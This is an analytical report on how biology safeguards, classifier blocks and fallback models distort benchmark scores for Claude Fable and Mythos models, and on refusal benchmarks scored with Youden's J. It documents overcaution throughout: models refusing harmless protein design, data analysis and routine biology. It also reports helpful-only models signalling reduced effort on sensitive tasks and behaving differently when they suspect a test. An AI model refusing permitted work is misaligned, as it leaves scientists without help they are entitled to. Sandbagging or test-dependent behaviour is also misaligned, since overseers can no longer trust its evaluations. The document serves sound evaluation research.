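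The two drops are compatible because the Vals Index contains little science. A law firm could reasonably look at the index and ignore refusals, but a biology department would learn almost nothing from the index about the answers it would get. Refusals that all fall in one or two subjects are especially hard to detect in an average over many subjects.

### The narrower classifiers of August

Fable 5's safeguards changed several times after launch. Anthropic suspended access to the model and later restored it. The AI data company Mercor retested the restored version on software tasks, found lower scores, and attributed them to added safeguards. The score for diagnosing faults fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for connecting software systems fell by only two points. These tasks don't involve biology, but the changes show why any score for Claude Fable 5 should be reported with the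 date of the test.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier allows, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reports that the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. By then, Claude Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

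The 85% figure comes from Anthropic and describes the questions its customers ask. The update was meant to help with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback, and Anthropic wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Blocks can fall sharply without raising the answer rate on a research benchmark. If, hypothetically, nine in ten of the questions blocked before August were everyday ones, Anthropic could have cut blocks by 85% by unblocking 94% of those and none of the research questions. The answer rate would probably rise more on a test of medical licensing questions than on LAB-Bench or the Virology Capabilities Test.

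### Fable 5.1 at Vals AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This appears to be the August figure repeated rather than a further cut. Anthropic also announced a programme, developed with the US government, for access to the biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

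Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals are still frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and again published some scores under both rules.

| Model and test | With fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.6 points |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.2 points |
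| Fable 5.1, GPQA Diamond | 93.43% | not given | – |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.0 point |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 6.0 points |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.2 points |

The share of GPQA questions that Fable 5.1 passed to a fallback is missing, and it is the figure that would matter most for biology and chemistry. Without it, the model's 93.43% could mean that it answered nearly every question itself or that it still passed 40% of them to a fallback. Vals AI has apparently changed the tests in the Vals Index since June, so Fable 5.1's lower score there than Fable 5's doesn't show a decline.

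A result is easier to interpret when the tester publishes the number of fallbacks, as with SRE Bench, a software test. Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 helped with 195 of its 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 handled the other 67 alone and completed 28 of them, or 42%. The success rate on the tasks with fallback help was 16% (32 of 195). The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, but calculating these rates requires no assumption about the fallback's accuracy. The corresponding figures for GPQA in June had to be estimated.

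For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes) across the Intelligence Index. In June it had reported fallbacks in about 8% of tasks. These figures don't show that refusals halved, because one is a share of tokens and the other is a share of tasks. Answers to chemistry questions are much shorter than answers to long programming tasks, so the fallback could answer every chemistry question in the index and still produce a small share of the tokens.

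Fable 5.1's results on other leaderboards suggest that refusals still affect its science scores. It is 1 to 5 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on three software tests that Snorkel AI lists. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses tasks from scientists' own work, Fable 5.1 scored 40.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. Refusals could plausibly explain much of that 23-point gap, but the leaderboard gives only the scores, and not all of the tasks are in biology.

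### LatchBio's runs on biology research tasks

The clearest evidence about Fable 5.1 in biology comes from LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data. It ran the model on all its benchmarks on release day, for a total of 10,552 runs. Fable 5.1 refused every long task and nearly all the tasks on therapeutics and biosecurity. On TxBench-PP, a therapeutics suite, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

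Seven answers are too few to measure competence. Even if all seven were right, a 95% Wilson interval for accuracy on tasks of that kind would run from 65% to 100%. The seven also passed a filter that stopped the other 93, so they are unlikely to be typical. If all seven were right, the end-to-end score would be 7%, but the score without refusals could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

LatchBio therefore described individual tasks on which Fable 5.1 reasoned better than Opus 5, rather than claiming a numerical gain. In one, the model had to count large structural changes in a person's genome. The software's default setting also included many changes that were too small to count, and Fable 5.1 corrected the setting while Opus 5 did not. In another, several measurements came from the same people at different times. Fable 5.1 allowed for this, but Opus 5 treated the measurements as independent and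 got the wrong answer. GeneBench-Pro problems depend on decisions like these, but LatchBio chose the examples after seeing the results, so they do not show how often Fable 5.1 was better.

The refusals depended on the subject and purpose of the task. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as studying how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist drugs. It also refused some human genome analyses whose risks were less obvious, such as studying how genetic variants affect a person's response to a medicine. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it readily wrote code to normalise data or correct for batch differences. A score on the tasks it answered would therefore mostly measure its skill in data processing and animal genomics.

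The refusal rate also depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. If its accuracy on the tasks it answered were 80% in both, its end-to-end score would be 41% in Pi and 67% in Claude Code. The harness would account for that 26-point difference, which between two models would normally look like a generation of progress.

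LatchBio did not establish why the harness mattered. One possible reason is that each harness puts different instructions and different amounts of raw data into the conversation that the classifiers screen. The direction of the effect also varied by model. With Opus 5, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so a tester cannot pick one harness to minimize refusals for all models.

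On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that a classifier blocked the prompt. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. In these later refusals, the model had typically already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, and in 40% of them it had opened a file in a format commonly used for single-cell data. The original request had passed the safeguards, so something in the data or the analysis probably triggered them.

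LatchBio recommends a fallback model so that users do not lose their progress, which makes sense for a working scientist. In a benchmark, however, Opus 5 may draw the final conclusion from data that Fable 5.1 cleaned, so crediting either model with the whole result would be misleading.

### When a block counts as a mistake

LatchBio's results are consistent with the 85% reduction, because Anthropic had said it would continue to block drug development and dual-use research, the subjects of many LatchBio tasks. The two companies would still describe the same refusal differently. A biologist who cannot get help with a variant that affects drug response would call it over-refusal. If Anthropic's rules restrict that request, Anthropic would not count the refusal as a false positive, because the classifier worked as intended.

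In June, developers did not pay for a refusal that came before any output. By November, Anthropic's updated *Refusals and fallback* listed "bio" among the categories in which developers pay for such refusals. Anthropic explained that it measured low volumes of false positives in these categories, and that charging would discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Biologists make up a small share of Anthropic's customers, so the volume of false positives could be low overall even if the rate among biologists were high. Because of the charge, a tester who runs a virology benchmark on these models may pay for many empty answers.

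Anthropic narrowed the safeguards again with Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on three of its products. If the August figure still described Fable 5.1 and users asked the same mix of questions, the two reductions would leave about 9% of the original blocks (0.15 × 0.6).

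Even so, the classifiers still block most biology research tasks, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that many biology queries still go to less capable models. No published biology score for Fable 5.2 appears to separate its own answers from the fallback's, so the effect of the latest change on benchmarks is unknown.

### The case for each way of scoring

Counting refusals as errors is the right rule for a developer who plans to use the model through the API without a fallback. In June, that developer would have received correct answers from Fable 5 to about 56% of GPQA Diamond questions, and nothing useful when a question was blocked. The rule also penalizes companies whose models refuse too often. However, readers who see Fable 5 in 94th place without an explanation might mistake the effect of a safeguard for a lack of knowledge.

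Blended scores better predict the quality of answers most people receive, because Anthropic's apps switch to the fallback automatically. A user who asked Fable 5 a GPQA question in the app had about a 93% chance of getting a correct answer, whichever model wrote it. But a blended score can rise when the company changes the fallback, even if the main model stays the same. If 41% of questions go to a fallback and its accuracy improves from 92% to 96%, the blended score rises by 1.6 points.

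Accuracy on answered items is the closest measure of what the model itself can do. For Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, it was probably about 94%, and certainly between 89% and 100% if the two published scores came from the same answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, which is about right for biology, where almost no answers were left to measure. The claim is too strong for GPQA as a whole, because Fable 5 answered at least 110 questions and the range for its accuracy on them is fairly narrow.

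A tester can compare several models fairly by scoring them only on the items that all of them answered. The software company Tessl did this in its test of coding agents, leaving out 26 tasks that Fable 5 had refused and Opus 4.8 had finished. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0.

If those 26 refusals counted as zero, Fable 5's average would fall to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would be ahead, provided it did about as well on those tasks as on the others. Both rankings are defensible. Excluding the refusals compares skill on the tasks both models attempted, while counting them as zero compares completed work. The excluded tasks made up less than 3% of the test, but they could reverse the order because the two models' scores are so close.

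In biology the shared set can become very small, because the most restrictive model limits its size. A comparison of ten models on TxBench-PP would have at most seven shared tasks if it included Fable 5.1. Adding Fable 5.1 would also change the other nine models' scores, even though their answers stayed the same. A tester could avoid this by comparing models in pairs and publishing the number of shared tasks for each pair, broken down by subject. The breakdown would show, for instance, whether a "biology" comparison covered only zebrafish and data cleaning.

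## Developers' biology tests with safeguards switched off

Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how much biology Claude Fable 5 knows, because its classifiers block most of the answers. Anthropic can get those answers by running the model with fewer safeguards. Developers test models this way before release, mainly to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish some of the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

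### Removing the classifiers or the refusal training

A developer can switch off the classifiers, but this does not change the model, which keeps its trained tendency to refuse. When OpenAI switched off its biology filter for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, the model still answered many practical questions with general advice.

A developer can also make a helpful-only version, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests or has had that training reversed. It should answer nearly everything, but the difference in training may also have affected its ability.

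In a hypothetical virology test of 100 questions, a model is correct on 80% of the questions it answers. When classifiers are on, they block 60 questions and the model declines 5 of the other 40. When they are off, the model receives all 100 questions and declines 25.

| Version | Questions answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model, all safeguards on | 35 | 28 |
| Same model, classifiers off | 75 | 60 |
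| Helpful-only version, ability unchanged | 100 | 80 |
| Helpful-only version, if retraining costs 5 points | 100 | 75 |

Switching off the classifiers more than doubles the score, to 60%, but that is still 20 points below the model's ability. The helpful-only version comes closer, at 75%, even if retraining has damaged it a little. But a tester who has only the 75% score cannot tell whether retraining did any damage.

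### Which version of Mythos 5 took which test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as the version without safeguards, which reflects the underlying model's abilities. "Without safeguards" here means that Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's extra classifiers. It still has refusal training, and Anthropic found that models with this training could underperform on some biological risk tests because they refused. Anthropic therefore ran those tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training.

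Customers also got different versions of Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners a version with only the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber ones still on. A biology score for "Mythos 5" therefore needs a note on which safeguards were active.

| Test | Version tested | Result | Comparison |
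|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Helpful-only | 0.77 and 0.91 | Anthropic's threshold for notable ability, 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Helpful-only | 0.56 | Expert virologists, 0.221 |
| DNA design task involving suppliers' safety checks | Helpful-only | 2 of 10 targets | Lower level of concern, 10 of 10 |
| RNA sequence modelling and design | Final Mythos 5 | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction | 57 people |
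| Prediction of virus-shell assembly | Final Mythos 5 | Highest median of the models tested | No human baseline |

The people in the RNA comparison came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours to find patterns in a set of measured sequences, predict the measurements for new ones and design better ones. Mythos 5 had a two-hour limit on its use of tools. Most biology benchmarks have a less demanding human baseline. Anthropic could use the final model because the task did not lead to refusals.

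Even with safeguards off, a model can score low for reasons other than lack of ability. On the first virology planning task, Mythos 5 scored slightly below the older Mythos Preview (0.77 versus 0.81). Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points under the rubric, and does not believe the newer model is less capable.

Anthropic also had six biologists with doctorates use the final Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Each biologist was paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams with one, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise. The evidence is suggestive at best, because if all six teams had been equally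 good, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places one time in five. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports a similar exercise with five teams, in which the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart.

### How much the fallback costs in biology

The June card also reports Mythos 5's scores on ordinary research tasks. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the gap between Mythos 5's scores and Opus 4.8's roughly measures how much performance biologists lost because of the classifiers.

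| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, problems that human experts solved | 83.9% | 80.4% | 3.5 points |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that they did not solve | 46.1% | 40.0% | 6.1 points |
| SpatialBench Verified | 69.2% | 66.6% | 2.6 points |
| SingleCellBench | 59.3% | 58.2% | 1.1 points |
| Structural biology | 87.2% | 79.0% | 8.2 points |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 66.7% | 59.6% | 7.1 points |
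| LABBench2, patent questions | 79.8% | 68.8% | 11.0 points |

In BioMysteryBench, the model gets raw data and must work out, for example, which gene was disabled in the sample. LatchBio's SpatialBench Verified and SingleCellBench test the analysis of gene activity in tissue and in single cells. The differences between the models on the two LatchBio sets are too small to mean much, since the standard error of a score on SpatialBench's 115 problems is about 4 points. On the other tests, the stronger model had a moderate lead. Biologists therefore got somewhat worse answers when their software fell back to Opus 4.8, and no answer when it had no fallback.

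Mythos 5 scored 69.2% on SpatialBench Verified. If Fable 5.1 were as accurate as the older Mythos 5 on the tasks it answered, its end-to-end scores would be about 35% in the Pi harness and 58% in Claude Code, given the refusal rates that LatchBio found.

Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for the research tasks and gives no refusal rates for them. Any refusals would have lowered the model's scores. The card discusses eight LABBench2 categories, all of which involve finding or reading information. It does not discuss cloning, a category in which GPT-5.2 often refused.

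### Hesitation in the helpful-only version

A helpful-only model can still refuse tasks, make deliberate errors or put in little effort. To check for this, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to screen 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, including 1,700 biology transcripts from the helpful-only version. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that Mythos Preview flagged.

Eight of the nine cases came from the helpful-only version. In six of these, the model considered refusing but then made a full attempt. In the other two, both from the DNA design task, the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended not to pursue the most sensitive part of the goal very hard. Anthropic could not tell whether this made the answers worse, because models also make similar trade-offs simply to complete the task.

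Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about 0.5%, so even if all eight had been complete failures caused by caution, they would have lowered the average score by no more than half a point. But this estimate depends on a model grader detecting the problem, and it would miss cases where a model underperformed out of caution without writing anything about it. Anthropic concluded that the hesitation probably had no significant effect, partly because several of its most important tests used harmless tasks.

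### Does the retraining change ability?

Anthropic expected the helpful-only and final versions of Mythos 5 to have broadly similar abilities in risky areas. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not directly compare the two.

According to the September card, specialists who tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found that it made overconfident plans, guessed quantities and rarely proposed new ideas. Anthropic saw the same weaknesses in the ordinary Mythos 5.1 but suspects they are somewhat worse in the helpful-only version. It says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment, and it is working on a remedy.

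The specialists' ratings fit this suspicion. Biologists who had tested both generations rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or worse, while Anthropic found modest overall gains across its tests. The retraining may have weakened the version the biologists used. The model may also have improved on well-defined tasks but not at open-ended planning.

A developer could separate these explanations by giving both versions a set of harmless biology tasks that neither refuses, such as the BioMysteryBench problems. If the helpful-only version scored 5 points lower on them, its scores on sensitive tasks would probably be too low by a similar amount. If the two versions scored the same, readers could trust the scores on sensitive tasks more.

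The September card is also unclear about which version Anthropic tested. Its summary of the risk results says Anthropic ran all the risk tests on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but its description of the biology tests says several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second account is probably correct, because it is more specific and matches what Anthropic did in June.

### A new test setup and a different order

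Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology planning tasks and succeeded on one of the ten DNA design targets. Anthropic had updated its software for the VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, and it published scores for two older models under both the old and updated versions.

| VCT setup | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.59 | 0.56 | not given |
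| New | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Opus 5 is 3 points ahead of Mythos 5 in the old setup and 4 points behind in the new one. The change of software moved each score by 3 or 4 points, and refusals had no obvious effect. Anthropic does not consider these shifts meaningful for its risk assessment, which is reasonable because all the scores are far above the experts' 0.221, but they matter for ranking the models.

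The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 with its refusal training in place, although the model refused nothing on this test. Anthropic used its own setup to measure 56% for a helpful-only version of Mythos 5. The 4-point difference is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 knows more virology.

### OpenAI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting

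OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes two tests of whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. One uses 108 questions from LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA, but OpenAI removed the answer options and asked for a short written answer. It also gave the questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus scored 54%.

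The other test, TroubleshootingBench, uses protocols that are harder to find online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each procedure. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI compares models' scores with that of the 80th-percentile expert, 36.4%.

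The choice of baseline affects what a developer can claim. A model that scored 48% on the open-response ProtocolQA would be above the median expert baseline but below the consensus baseline. With 108 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the test could barely distinguish the model's score from either baseline. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, but each group of three shares a protocol, so they provide less evidence than 156 unrelated questions would.

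OpenAI lists training a helpful-only version of a model as one way to bring out its full ability. Which version is tested matters even for routine laboratory work, as GPT-5.2's refusals on cloning tasks showed. Anthropic's protocol troubleshooting test uses different questions and allows web search, so Mythos 5's score of 66.7% on it cannot be compared with a score on either of OpenAI's tests.

### Outside evaluators with special access

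Developers sometimes give other organisations access to model versions that the public cannot use. The consulting firm Deloitte ran some of the expert testing of the helpful-only Mythos 5, and Frontier Design ran the exercise on the rice fungus. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished sequences for the RNA and virus-shell tests and graded the RNA results. The advantages are that the model cannot have seen the answers in training and the developer does not grade its own RNA test.

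Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two models as one underlying model. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the research nonprofit METR tested it before release. Not all of this testing concerned biology. METR's work on the two previous generations, for example, was about how far the models could automate AI research.

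Most researchers still cannot repeat these tests. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's recently expanded Life Sciences Verification Program. An approved laboratory could run a public benchmark on the model with classifiers blocking fewer questions, which would provide a useful check on Anthropic's results. But the model would still have its refusal training, so the laboratory could not reproduce the helpful-only version's scores.

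### Prompts, tools and suspicion of a test

A model that answers every question can still score below its ability if the tester gives it poor instructions, too little time or faulty tools. In June, Anthropic found that errors in the software connecting Opus 4.8 to its tools had slightly affected the model's earlier biology scores, and published corrected ones.

The RNA test shows how much a model's score can depend on the setup. In a second round, Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and raised the limit on tool use from two hours to 24. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its predictions across the whole set of sequences. Its first-round score was therefore fair for one short attempt but underestimated what it could do with feedback and more time.

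Test conditions can also make a model look more useful than it would be in practice. Anthropic notes that getting the best scientific work from its models still takes a lot of expertise, and that performance dropped quickly when users gave poor directions. Anthropic also did not test the models' biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it could not tell whether the designs would work.

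Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In one June transcript, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 gave as one reason for helping that the task looked like a safety evaluation. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In June, Anthropic found no worrying signs that the final Mythos 5 was deliberately underperforming. But if a model helps more readily because it believes it is being tested, its score overstates how willing it would be to help elsewhere, even if the score accurately measures its knowledge.

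## BioTIER, RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal as measures of willingness

BioTIER, RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal, all published in 2026, measure refusals with a model's safeguards on. Developers switch safeguards off when testing what a model knows, so that refusals do not hide the answers. Each suite contains both risky requests and ordinary biology, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the risky requests alone.

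### What each suite asks

SecureBio's BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model open to the general public should refuse and 144 that it should answer. The prompts to refuse consist of 249 on the narrow set of topics most relevant to catastrophe and 149 on dual-use research. The prompts to answer cover harmless biology, but 10 of their 24 themes, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, are close to the boundary between the two groups.

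Each model responds to every prompt ten times, without tools. If the provider's system returns a stop code for refusal, the response counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models vote on whether the response contains the specific information requested. A full answer with a warning counts as an answer, and general background in place of the requested information counts as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the responses they graded.

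RefusalBench, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, has 47 sets of three prompts on protein design and related computing tasks. Within a set, only the target changes. In one set, each prompt is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third. If a model refuses only the third prompt, the target is the likely reason.

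LatchBio and American Wetware built BioSecBench-Refusal to test agents that work with data files. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research. One is to design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, as developers of antivenom do. The other 46 tasks are invented and contain a hidden hazard, which an agent can find only by analysing the attached data.

| Feature | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
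|---|---|---|---|
| Risky items | 398 | 47, plus 47 borderline | 46 |
| Harmless or routine items | 144 | 47 | 61 |
| Tested | 52 models | 19 models | 16 pairs of model and harness |
| Share of risky items refused | 5.6% to 96.4% | 0% to 100% | 1% to 62% |
| Share of harmless or routine items refused | about 0% to 24% | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% |

On BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest risky prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of them. GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1%, the highest rate among open-weight models. However, Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one of the highest-risk themes, which the paper does not name for safety reasons. That theme also accounted for over 40% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered.

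### Who decides what a model should refuse

A refusal benchmark also needs an answer key, but the key is a judgement about policy. SecureBio developed BioTIER's risk categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at MIT. Several AI companies helped pay for the work, but Marshall and colleagues report that funders had no part in choosing the categories or prompts.

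The right response on BioTIER also depends on who is asking. SecureBio wants models to refuse the 149 dual-use prompts from the public but answer them for verified researchers. A model for verified biologists that followed this policy perfectly would refuse 249 of the 398 prompts (63%), which would look like a mediocre safeguard on a chart of public models.

RefusalBench labels protein targets using official lists instead of expert judgement. It labels a human protein benign if it has no biosecurity flag. It labels a target dual-use if a public protein database lists it as a toxin, or if it comes from an organism that is on the American government's list of select agents or requires the highest level of laboratory containment. Anyone can check these labels, but they depend only on the target, not on the purpose of the request. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research setting, and a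 protein that binds a toxin may well be a treatment for it.

BioSecBench-Refusal counts the cobra toxin task as routine work. Under RefusalBench's toxin rule, a similar request would count as dual-use, and refusing it would improve a model's score.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* does not set a correct refusal rate. It uses routine tasks to measure strictness, and argues that the tasks are legitimate because scientific journals have already published such work. Its builders have a stake in the outcome, as do most builders of these suites. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the senior authors, on using frontier models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

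### Youden's J

A model's overall refusal rate mixes good refusals with bad ones. Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing, separates them:

J = refusal rate on risky prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

A model that refuses 95% of risky prompts and 90% of benign ones has a J of 0.05. One that refuses 80% of risky prompts and 5% of benign ones has a J of 0.75, although it refuses fewer of both. A model that refuses every risky prompt and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses at random scores about 0 whatever its refusal rate, and a negative score means the model refuses benign prompts more often than risky ones.

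Weidener and colleagues used J to show that the refusal rate is a poor guide to how well a model's safeguards work. RefusalBench has equal numbers of benign, borderline and dual-use prompts, so if a model refuses shares *B*, *M* and *D* of them,

overall refusal rate = (*B* + *M* + *D*)/3

J = *D* − *B*

When a model refuses a larger share of benign prompts, its overall refusal rate rises and its J falls. In May 2026, overall refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

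| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
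| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Grok 4.20 ranks seventh of the 19 models by overall refusal rate but first by J. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but ranks thirteenth by J because it refused nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them concerned harmless human proteins. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the additional refusals could only lower Opus 4.7's J.

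Grok's first place is less secure than the table suggests. With *n* prompts in each group, the standard error of J is approximately

√(*D*(1 − *D*)/*n* + *B*(1 − *B*)/*n*)

For Grok, with 47 prompts per group, this is about 0.06, which gives a margin of 0.12 either way. The margin for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about 0.13, and the two models differ by only 0.11. The evidence that Grok told the groups apart better than Kimi or Opus 4.7 did is much stronger.

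### What J leaves out

J depends on which prompts count as risky. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly request harmful help, with no research purpose, which nearly all models should refuse. If these replace the dual-use group in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, moving it from eighth place to second. The model refused almost all of the openly harmful requests but helped with most research on dangerous targets. That is a weakness only if models should refuse such research, which the benchmark cannot establish.

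The prompts in RefusalBench are also imperfectly matched. Weidener and colleagues checked that the three groups of prompts had similar lengths and that no technical keyword appeared in only one group. But the dual-use prompt published as an example describes its target as a toxin and a select agent, so a simple keyword filter could have refused it.

J also gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake, answering risky prompts and refusing permitted ones. On BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts and 23.7% of the permitted ones, for a J of 0.73. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the risky prompts in July and only about 2% of the permitted ones, for almost the same J.

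Suppose that both models received 10,000 biology requests, 10 of them dangerous, and refused each kind at these rates. Claude would refuse nine or ten of the dangerous requests and about 2,400 legitimate ones. Gemini would refuse seven dangerous requests and about 200 legitimate ones. Real users would probably get fewer refusals, since many of BioTIER's permitted prompts are deliberately close to the boundary. A hospital and a biosecurity agency could reasonably prefer different models, and they could not use J to choose between them.

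### How much harmless biology models refuse

Over-refusal looks rare on BioTIER. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models, and the two strictest of them mostly refused prompts close to the boundary. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal a minority failure for this reason.

Some of the same models refuse legitimate requests far more often on the other two suites. GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of BioTIER's permitted prompts, but 57.9% of the benign prompts on RefusalBench and 44% of the routine tasks on BioSecBench-Refusal. The most likely reason is that BioTIER's permitted prompts are mostly short and conceptual, while the other suites ask the model to design something or analyse data. The same model may therefore answer a student who asks how an enzyme works but refuse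 a biologist who wants to redesign one.

RefusalBench allows a closer look at this because its benign prompts all concern human proteins. Anthropic's four models refused 10% of these prompts when the task was to predict a protein's structure and 84% when it was to design an enzyme. They refused every benign request to make a protein more stable, though there were only three such prompts. Weidener and colleagues think the models, or the filters around them, react to how directly someone could apply the result. That fits the pattern, but they did not reword the prompts to rule out a reaction to particular words.

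BioTIER's permitted prompts are shorter and less practical than its risky ones, so a model could get a good J partly by refusing long, practical requests. RefusalBench avoids this problem by keeping the task constant, which limits it to a much narrower part of biology.

### Hazards hidden in the data

On BioSecBench-Refusal, nearly every pair of model and harness refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard, so J would be negative for those pairs. The highest refusal rates were 74% on routine tasks and 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. If the same pair had both, its J would be −0.12.

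A negative J here does not mean that models prefer dangerous work, because the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", the writers of the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words, and the provider filters behind most refusals act before the agent examines any data. Pairs that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. *BioSecBench-Refusal* attributes this to filters that react to the wording of a request. That is a reasonable reading, but the benchmark's design makes such filters look as bad as possible.

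Because the hazards are concealed, this part of the suite also tests competence. An agent that fails to recognise a toxin from its sequence will help to produce it, however cautious it is. A low refusal rate on these tasks can mean that the agent is willing to help with something dangerous or that it failed to notice the danger, and the rate does not distinguish between the two.

To examine this, Wintermute and colleagues ran the tasks again and asked the agents to judge whether to accept each one instead of doing it. To get credit on a hazardous task, an agent had to refuse and name a correct reason. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models identified between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards. They had refused 13% of the hazardous tasks when asked to do them. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that reasoning about the biology helps. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose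 by more, from 4% to 20%, on top of the 40% that OpenAI's filter blocked.

### Scores that change after release

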